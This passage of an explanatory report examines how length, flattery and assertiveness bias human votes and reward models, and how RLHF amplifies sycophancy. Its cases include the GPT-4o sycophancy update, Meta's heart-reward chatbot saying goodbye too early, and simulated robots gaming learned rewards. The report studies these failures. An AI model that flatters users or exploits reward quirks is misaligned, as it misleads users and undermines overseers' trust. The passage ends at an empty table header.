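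In the Arena data, longer answers still win more often when model strength and accuracy are controlled, so length is much closer to being a distractor there than in HUMAINE. But Fradkin and colleagues didn't control for completeness, so some of the reward may be for useful detail. The MOOVE figures look worse because longer answers won and also contained more errors, but the failure rates don't control for difficulty, so difficult cases may have produced both the longer answers and the errors.

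In other datasets, length and quality are almost impossible to separate. In 99.3% of the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer that researchers had designed to be better was also longer.

It isn't clear why HUMAINE differs. The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words, so extra words may have added information that modern answers already contain. But answers in the Arena data averaged 800 tokens, and longer ones still won. Recruiting participants can't be the whole explanation either, because PRISM recruited its raters too. HUMAINE participants have to read at least three turns from two models, which may make them less patient with long answers, but nobody has tested this.

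Preferences also vary within a dataset. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of Arena users prefer shorter answers, and that the advantage of an answer one standard deviation longer rises from 60% to 66% on some kinds of prompt. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. A different mix of people and prompts could therefore change the average effect of length even if nobody's preferences changed.

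Prolific advises developers, "Don't optimise length, and don't fear it either". That advice suits HUMAINE's votes, but scoring longer answers higher would be justified for a reward model trained on Arena's votes. So developers need to run the tests on the votes that will train their reward model.

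## Confirming the effect by changing only the feature

Sycophancy passes Prolific's tests, but those tests use votes on existing model answers, so they can't prove that praise causes wins. A model might praise a user's draft mainly in answers that also include specific comments. If nobody scored how specific the comments were, a regression could attribute the extra wins from those comments to the praise, even after controlling for model strength and goal achievement. To show that praise causes wins, researchers have to change only the praise and keep the rest of the answer the same.

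### One answer, with and without praise

A user might ask for comments on a cover letter for a bakery job. One version of the answer reads, "Your second paragraph repeats the first, so cut it. Mention your food hygiene certificate near the top." The other begins "What a wonderful letter!", followed by the same two sentences. These form a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that are meant to differ in only one feature. The advice is identical, so better advice can't explain a preference for either version.

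If 400 people see the pair in random order and 224 choose the version with praise, that version wins 56% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.27. If people had no preference, a result this lopsided would occur less than 2% of the time. The preference might still be specific to this letter or to the word "wonderful", so a proper test needs many prompts and many ways of praising.

Confirming the effect this way also needs many votes. If the added sentence raised sycophancy by one standard deviation and had the effect Prolific estimates, the version with the praise would win 52.8% of the time. A researcher would need about 2,400 votes for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If the sentence raised sycophancy by two standard deviations, about 600 votes would be enough.

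The praised version in this pair is four words longer, so it would be sensible to test a third version that opens with a neutral sentence of the same length as the praise. Praise is also more noticeable when the rest of the text is identical, so it may sway people more than in an ordinary comparison. Asking each person to rate only one version avoids this, but it adds noise because some people rate more generously than others.

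### Rewrites that change too much

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to add or remove the feature. The model tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with film reviews. Their feature was whether a review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant and the others to start with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. The table shows how a reward model scored one review.

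| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points, when the real cause is the typos. The remedy is to ask GPT-4o to reverse its own change and then compare the two rewrites. Both have been through GPT-4o, so neither has typos, and the difference is zero. For an answer that starts without praise, the estimate is

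effect of praise = reward(rewrite with praise added) − reward(second rewrite with the praise removed)

and the researcher averages this over many answers. In the vowel experiment, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos Reber and colleagues added, while the estimate from single rewrites became more and more wrong.

The method assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption could easily fail for praise. If the language model softens its criticism of the cover letter when it adds praise, and sharpens it again when it removes the praise, the two rewrites differ in criticism as well. There is also no objective way to check that a rewrite changed only the feature, so somebody has to read a sample.

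Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models. Length had a much smaller effect on the reward than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested, and they concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models was an attempt to remove the length bias of another, and the improvement was smaller than it had first appeared.

### Confident answers and missed errors

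An earlier experiment changed the instructions to the models instead of editing their answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make five models sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer and were told to look up doubtful facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

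| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between the crowdworkers' and researchers' counts is too large to dismiss.

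These answers weren't counterfactual pairs. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The shorter length may explain why the cautious answers contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive answers.

Human accuracy ratings can therefore be biased in the same way as ratings from an AI judge that reacts to flattery. Controlling for these human ratings would understate how much assertiveness acts as a distractor.

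### How people rate sycophantic answers

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply about it. In a third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned whether the AI affirmed what participants had done or told them they were in the wrong.

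Participants rated the affirming replies about 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it, but their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 10–28%. One experiment separately varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and this made no significant difference to the quality ratings. The preference was therefore for the affirmation itself rather than a friendly tone.

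However, "you were right" and "you were wrong" are different answers, whereas the two comments on the cover letter gave the same advice. The experiments had no neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The results show that people would rather hear that they were right, but not that they would choose an answer because it added a compliment.

In two later studies that included an ordinary chatbot for comparison, extra sycophancy brought no gain. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 participants discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of these three versions or with the ordinary one. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.64 points lower with the objective version than with the ordinary one, and ratings for respect were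 0.78 points lower. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, matching the user's stated view 72–80% of the time on tests where a neutral model would match it half the time.

In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails was almost the same in every group. Higher ratings therefore don't seem to reflect more useful feedback, as one would expect with a distractor, but the ratings and the emails came from different people doing different tasks. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed both agreement and tone, so either could have lowered the objective version's ratings.

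In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. The difference was 59 points for a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

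These results would be consistent with each other if people dislike being contradicted, are comfortable with the amount of agreement they usually get, and gain nothing from more. This is only a conjecture, because the studies used different tasks and models. If it is right, a single odds ratio for sycophancy averages over answers where more sycophancy helps and answers where it doesn't, so researchers would need to test adding praise to plain answers separately from adding it to flattering ones.

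*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) is a registered trial that could clarify how much people value agreement when the AI is wrong. The plan was for 800 people to answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's answers to 30 of them. Some would learn the correct answer before rating. Others would rate without being told it, as people who label training data usually do, and learn it afterwards. The registry gives no results.

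The cleanest comparison in this design uses questions that both the participant and the AI get wrong. The AI sometimes repeats the participant's mistake and sometimes makes a different one, so agreement varies while correctness stays the same. When the AI is right, it agrees only with participants who were also right, so a difference in ratings could come from other differences between people who know the answer and people who don't.

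### Reward models compared with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and their co-workers gave the same counterfactual pairs to people and reward models. The pairs covered five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs using the double-rewrite method and collected three human judgements per pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored both versions.

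People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time and the reward models 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%, so the reward models were nearly indifferent to jargon while people disliked it. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The human average hides differences between features, since people liked structure but disliked length and jargon.

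For sycophancy, people were split about evenly, and the reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. This doesn't contradict Prolific's result, because with 100 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, far more than the 2.8 points that Prolific's odds ratio implies. Three language models acting as judges, however, chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time.

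Some of the pairs also differed in more than the feature. In the example for length, the short answer says that exercise reduces stress, and the long one also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. The long answer therefore contains more information and more jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with a few ordinary examples mixed in. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

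| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers made the human judgements on vagueness themselves, because the questions needed expertise. The estimates for sycophancy and structure are in the wrong direction. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did. That is likely, because the feature always appears in the losing answer of the added pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to penalise the feature, although the aim was for the model to ignore it.

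### AI judges and perturbed training data

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether language model judges are easier to distract when they compare two answers directly or when they score each one separately. They started with answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, and recorded which of two answers each of four judges preferred. Another language model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate or more polite, with instructions not to change or correct any facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two directly, but in only 9% when they scored each one from 1 to 7.

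The experiment had no control in which the answer was rewritten without adding a distractor, so other improvements may have caused some of the switches, which is the problem double rewriting is meant to solve. But both formats used the same rewritten answers, so those improvements can't easily explain why direct comparison produced so many more switches.

Another test used pairs in which both answers followed all the formatting instructions. The judges could declare a tie when comparing answers directly, but did so only 2–7% of the time. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score 85–93% of the time. Separate scoring was still fine enough to detect real differences. When one answer broke an instruction but sounded more assertive, separate scoring reliably identified the better answer, while direct comparison became much less accurate.

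This is a reason to collect separate scores when language models provide the training labels. It is less clear whether separate scores would help with human raters. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments each rated a single AI's replies, with nothing to compare them to, and still preferred the affirming ones.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) combined a regression with an experiment, comparing a reward model before and after its developers trained it on hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 19 features, and the researchers regressed the reward on these labels while controlling for the prompt. Before training, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features. After training, it scored 2.09 points higher. The model already rewarded eloquence before this training, which reduced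 the bonus from 1.40 points to 0.81.

Revel and colleagues had a small language model change the style of 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the original human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only positive tone had a significant effect. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.13 when the chosen answer became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small, and the rewrites could change several features at once. The result also depends on the assumption that people would have made the same choice after the rewrite, which nobody checked.

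### Votes, reward model or both

Developers can find where a distractor is, and therefore what to fix, by showing the same counterfactual pairs to people and to the reward model.

| Do people favour the feature? | Does the reward model? | Where the distractor is | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Reward model only | Add counterfactual pairs with human labels |
| Yes | No | Votes only | Change how votes are collected before training on them again |
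| Yes | Yes | Both | Get labels that don't depend on the same preference |

The length result in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* belongs in the top row. People usually rejected the longer version when little else differed, so their judgements on such pairs can correct the reward model. Jargon is a milder case of the same problem. In a sample of the reward models' training data, answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it, probably because they were better in other ways.

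More votes from the same kind of people won't help when people favour the distractor too. If crowdworkers miss errors in assertive answers, their labels on new pairs will contain the same mistake, so the developer needs experts to check the facts. A feature that both people and the reward model favour may also be useful. In the same training data, the structured answer won 65.5% of the time when the other had no structure, but a list can make instructions easier to follow. Before training a reward model to ignore lists, a developer should check whether lists help users achieve their goals.

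## How a distractor enters the reward and grows in training

In HUMAINE, sycophancy raises a 50% win rate to 52.8%. A reward model can learn even this slight preference as a bonus, and training then pushes the policy toward sycophancy in every answer.

### From votes to a reward

Suppose a reward model trains on many pairs in which the more flattering answer wins 52.8% of the time and nothing else separates the two. The loss is lowest when the model predicts that same probability, so it learns to score the flattering answer 0.113 higher. That bonus looks the same in the total score as a bonus for better advice.

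A reward model turns voters' occasional preference into a consistent one. If 1,000 people compared two equally good comments on a cover letter, about 528 would pick the more flattering one. The reward model would score that comment higher all 1,000 times, so a developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer would always get the flattery. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. At Stiennon and colleagues' β of 0.05, the ideal policy would write the flattering version nearly ten times as often as a plain one that was equally likely before training.

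*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces the same process for biases caused by raters' state when they vote. It compares a reward model trained with the bias to one trained without it, and shows how the difference changes the relative odds of two answers under the ideal policy. In practice, the size of the change also depends on the policy's capacity, the training procedure and how much the reward varies between answers.

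The bonus could also be larger than 0.113. A reward model is normally given only the text of the answers, so it can't fit a separate strength for each language model, as Prolific's within-model regression does. If the more flattering answers in the training pairs tend to come from stronger models, the bonus could approach the pooled coefficient of 0.285. It probably wouldn't reach it, because a reward model scores the whole answer and can reward some of the stronger models' other qualities directly.

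### The best of sixteen answers

Best-of-n shows how much a bonus of this size can change the answers users see. Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let G be an answer's goal achievement and S its sycophancy, each in standard deviations from the model's average. With HUMAINE's within-model coefficients as weights, the reward is

reward = 0.247·G + 0.113·S

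Assume that G and S are independent and normally distributed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that the expected reward of the best answer is then the standard deviation of the reward multiplied by the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For 16 draws, that maximum is about 1.77. The standard deviation of the reward is √(0.247² + 0.113²), or 0.272, and each feature rises in proportion to its weight:

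rise in goal achievement = 1.77 × 0.247 / 0.272 = 1.61

rise in sycophancy = 1.77 × 0.113 / 0.272 = 0.74

The table compares this with a reward for goal achievement alone and with one that uses the pooled coefficients, 0.399 and 0.285. The rises are in standard deviations.

| Reward | Rise in goal achievement | Rise in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal achievement only | 1.77 | 0 |
| Within-model weights | 1.61 | 0.74 |
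| Pooled weights | 1.44 | 1.03 |

Sycophancy adds nothing to the task here, but the average answer chosen with the within-model weights is more sycophantic than 77% of the answers the model would normally write. With the pooled weights, it is more sycophantic than 85% of them. A developer who measured only goal achievement would be pleased with either result, since even the pooled weights produce about four-fifths of the possible gain. Sampling more answers would raise both features further, and with the within-model weights, sycophancy always rises by 0.46 standard deviations for each standard deviation of goal achievement.

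This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it rests on four assumptions:

- The reward depends on these two features and nothing else.
- The reward model has learned HUMAINE's coefficients exactly.
- The features are independent and normally distributed.
- The two features vary among the 16 answers in the same proportion as in HUMAINE's comparisons.

The first assumption is certainly false, and it makes the rises too large. If the two features accounted for only a quarter of the variance in the reward, both rises would halve. The assumption of normality is doubtful too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted the scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and found that they departed systematically from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails, where best-of-n selects its answers.

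The last assumption could be wrong in either direction. HUMAINE mostly compares different models, but these 16 answers come from one model and may all achieve the goal about equally well. If goal achievement varied only half as much as assumed, sycophancy would rise by about 1.2 standard deviations instead of 0.74, because goal achievement would account for less of the variation in reward.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

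In this calculation, the reward always favours sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general condition under which training increases sycophancy. It defines sycophancy more narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user states or implies. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." A sycophantic answer agrees, and a corrective answer explains that muscle can't turn into fat.

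Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, and let r be its reward. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty of β,

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / (average of e^(r/β))

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average value of e^(r/β). If the optimisation is gentle, meaning that β is large, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

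How much training increases agreement depends on how often the starting model already agrees. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.1 more than every correcting one, and β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. A model that agreed 20% of the time would end up agreeing 65% of the time. A model that reliably knows the facts and sticks to them might start at 1%, and would reach only 7%.

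Stronger optimisation can reverse the effect on a distractor such as agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 1% score 10. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so weak optimisation increases agreement. Strong optimisation favours the few excellent corrections, so agreement falls. The opposite can happen if a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n, where a larger n gives more weight to the highest scores.

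They then trace the difference in reward back to votes on pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the average difference in reward equals the average log-odds of people choosing the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when most votes favour agreement. For example, people might choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. Agreeing answers would win 54% of all votes, yet the average log-odds would be −0.09, and the reward would favour correction on average.

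Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also votes, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. HUMAINE and Chatbot Arena both collect votes this way. The conjecture is untested, but a developer could check it by having other people vote on the same pairs.

To test how often agreement earns a higher reward, the researchers took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). They generated 128 answers per prompt, half with an instruction to support the user and half with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

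A best-of-n test with a different language model confirmed that this difference predicts the effect of optimisation. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. Optimisation therefore made answers more truthful on most prompts, but the overall effect depends on the sizes of the two changes. The same language model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

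The figure of 30–40% may partly reflect style, because the instruction to support the user probably also made answers more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for sentiment or length. The three reward models were fairly small, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, although the share of affected prompts was similar for all of them.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

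λ = max(0, β × log(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the example where agreeing answers score 0.1 more, λ is 0.1, which exactly cancels the advantage. The researchers prove that this penalty produces the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. The penalty does not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

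They haven't tested the penalty in training. It requires a detector that recognises both explicit and implied agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Penalising one feature can also shift the pressure onto another, which is called bias substitution.

Some direct evidence suggests that policies learn sycophancy from the reward. *BiasReducer* edited a reward model to reduce its biases, then compared policies trained with the original and edited versions. The policies trained with the edited version were less sycophantic and less verbose. The edited version also chose less sycophantic answers in best-of-n.

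### Behaviour outside the training data

Best-of-n can only select among answers the starting model already produces. Reinforcement learning can move a policy towards behaviour absent from the reward model's training data, where a feature with a small weight can dominate the reward.

In 2022, Tien and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated robots that had to reach for a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

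| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test preferences | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards failed badly even though they predicted nearly all the test preferences. Each reward model scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so the training algorithm wasn't the cause.

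The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement was associated with a slightly higher true reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. By spinning, the robot reached speeds far outside the training data, and the bonus for speed outweighed the penalty for missing the target. This problem couldn't be detected with the test preferences, because they came from the same kinds of movement as the training data.

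Removing distractors, such as joint speeds and angles, from the reward model's inputs greatly improved the reaching robot's performance, almost in proportion to the number removed. The feeding robot didn't benefit, because its main problem was a feature that did matter, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned that moving the spoon further back was always better, and the robot moved it behind the person's head.

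The scratching robot still failed without distractors, even with more data and a larger reward model. It improved greatly once the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully. The reward model apparently could not infer this from positions and forces.

The researchers also tried penalising behaviour that differed from the training data, but performance got even worse. They estimated the difference with another trained network, which the robot could also exploit. The KL penalty in RLHF is less vulnerable to this because developers compute it directly from the probabilities of the starting model and the model being trained. However, it measures how far apart the two models are, not whether the reward is still reliable.

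These robots had small reward models with a few dozen numerical inputs, so it was easy to delete joint speed, but nobody can delete flattery from the text of an answer in the same way. The warning about test accuracy applies equally to language models. Held-out votes from the same source contain the same bias, so a reward model can predict them well because it has learned the distractor.

### Why a leaderboard can miss the change

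A ranking depends only on differences between models, so the 0.99 correlation between Prolific's ordinary ranking and its taste board, which removes surface features, does not show that sycophancy hardly matters.

Suppose all developers train on similar votes, and every model becomes one standard deviation more sycophantic. Each model gains 0.113 in strength, so the differences between them and the predicted win rates stay the same. Users get more flattery from every model, but neither ranking changes. If only one model had become more sycophantic, it would have gained on the others.

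Detecting a shared change requires measuring sycophancy itself over time. Prolific did this and found almost no correlation (about 0.01) between how recently a model joined HUMAINE and how sycophantic it is. One developer's flagship went from among the most sycophantic models to roughly neutral in a single generation. The 0.99 correlation is therefore not a sign that models have drifted together, but it couldn't have ruled this out.

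Prolific found that the share of contests between models decided on surface features rose from 6.6% towards 9%. Over roughly the same period, from mid-2025 to 2026, the lead of wins on effectiveness over wins on length or flattery narrowed from about 10 percentage points to about 6. If both figures count the same contests, the ratio of effectiveness wins to surface-feature wins fell from about 2.5:1 to about 1.7:1, so Prolific's overall ratio of 2.49:1 may overstate the current one.

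Prolific attributes the change to models becoming closer in quality, and the within-model coefficients show how this could happen. If one answer is a standard deviation better at achieving the goal and the other is a standard deviation more sycophantic, the better answer should win about 53% of the time. If its advantage shrinks to 0.4 standard deviations, the more sycophantic answer becomes very slightly more likely to win, even though voters' preferences haven't changed.

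In training, as in the best-of-16 calculation, the reward can select more strongly for sycophancy when a policy's answers are all about equally effective. Better models could therefore make distractors a bigger problem.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Evidence from deployed chatbots is harder to interpret because companies usually change several things at once. Meta published an unusually clear comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this reward had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of the three.

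| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so the word itself probably had little effect. But the policy learned to say goodbye, sometimes turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its tone became more cheerful, but its answers stayed about the same length.

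The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the reward probably caused these changes. Goodbyes were associated with twice the chance of a heart, and rewarding hearts made goodbyes four times as common. Users give hearts to single messages rather than choosing between two, but the feedback shapes behaviour in the same way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, markedly more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

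According to the longer account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose the primary reward falls by 0.10 for each standard deviation of flattery in an answer, while a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rises by 0.30. With the primary reward alone, training reduces flattery. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs reward 0.3, the total change is −0.07 + 0.09 = +0.02, so training increases flattery. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the effect of training on flattery.

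OpenAI's usual pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Most of its offline tests looked good, and none of the required tests measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the people who tried the update liked it. The update would be expected to do well there if it had learned to win approval, because the A/B tests rewarded approval too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

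Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI itself is more cautious. It calls its explanation an "early assessment", says that several changes "may have played a part", and describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift.

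The new signal may not have been the whole cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI went back to was also too sycophantic, and that CEO Sam Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The signal was introduced in April, so it can't explain the March version's behaviour. OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so earlier versions may have used them in some other way.

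To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to compare the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the new reward signal, and it doesn't report such a comparison in either of its posts. The signal likely contributed to the sycophancy, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

### The goblins

The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

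OpenAI then compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only when the prompt was present.

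This evidence is stronger than what OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because OpenAI identified a particular reward, showed that it favoured the behaviour, and tracked the behaviour as it grew. But the outputs weren't counterfactual pairs. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playfulness, with goblins as a side effect. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining the model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared.

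The goblin case shows how a quirk in a reward can spread through a model's behaviour, but not how a preference among voters enters the reward, because OpenAI doesn't say that the Nerdy reward came from people's choices.

OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards contained goblins, and the model began to mention goblins more often. Its outputs were then used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and this strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It investigated further and also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

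Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), then tested them under others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but it could stay largely confined when the training prompt produced a more distinctive persona. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, the behaviour tended to spread less the further the training prompt's persona was from the model's default.

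By itself, this suggests that with a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy, many of the goblins should have appeared only under that prompt. But Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training without a system prompt made later habits spread more. When both rounds of training used goblins, the gap between the goblin rate under the training prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. This is consistent with OpenAI's view that reusing the model's outputs helped spread the habit, although the experiment used only imitation, not OpenAI's reward.

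OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction for Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

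## Removing a distractor and checking the trained model

OpenAI could drop the reward that favoured goblins because it had retired the personality the reward was for. A developer can't do the same with a reward model that favours flattery, because that model also rewards good advice. The repair has to remove the reward for flattery and keep the rest. Developers have tried this by changing the training pairs, the reward model or the training of the policy.

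### Training on ties

Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers to the data and labels them at random, or includes each pair twice with opposite labels. The two comments on the cover letter, with and without "What a wonderful letter!", would make a suitable pair because they give the same advice.

Suppose the reward model scores the praised comment 1 point higher. Its loss is 0.31 when the label favours that comment and 1.31 when it favours the other, an average of 0.81. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 with either label. Training therefore brings the scores closer together, which it can only do by reducing the bonus for praise. The reward model learns to ignore praise, whereas the repair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tended to make reward models penalise the added feature.

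In one test, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learned to recommend one of two hotels through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Price, star rating, amenities and distance from a convention centre determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number and lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value. The table shows how often the model picked the better hotel when the test data kept, removed or reversed that correlation.

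| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
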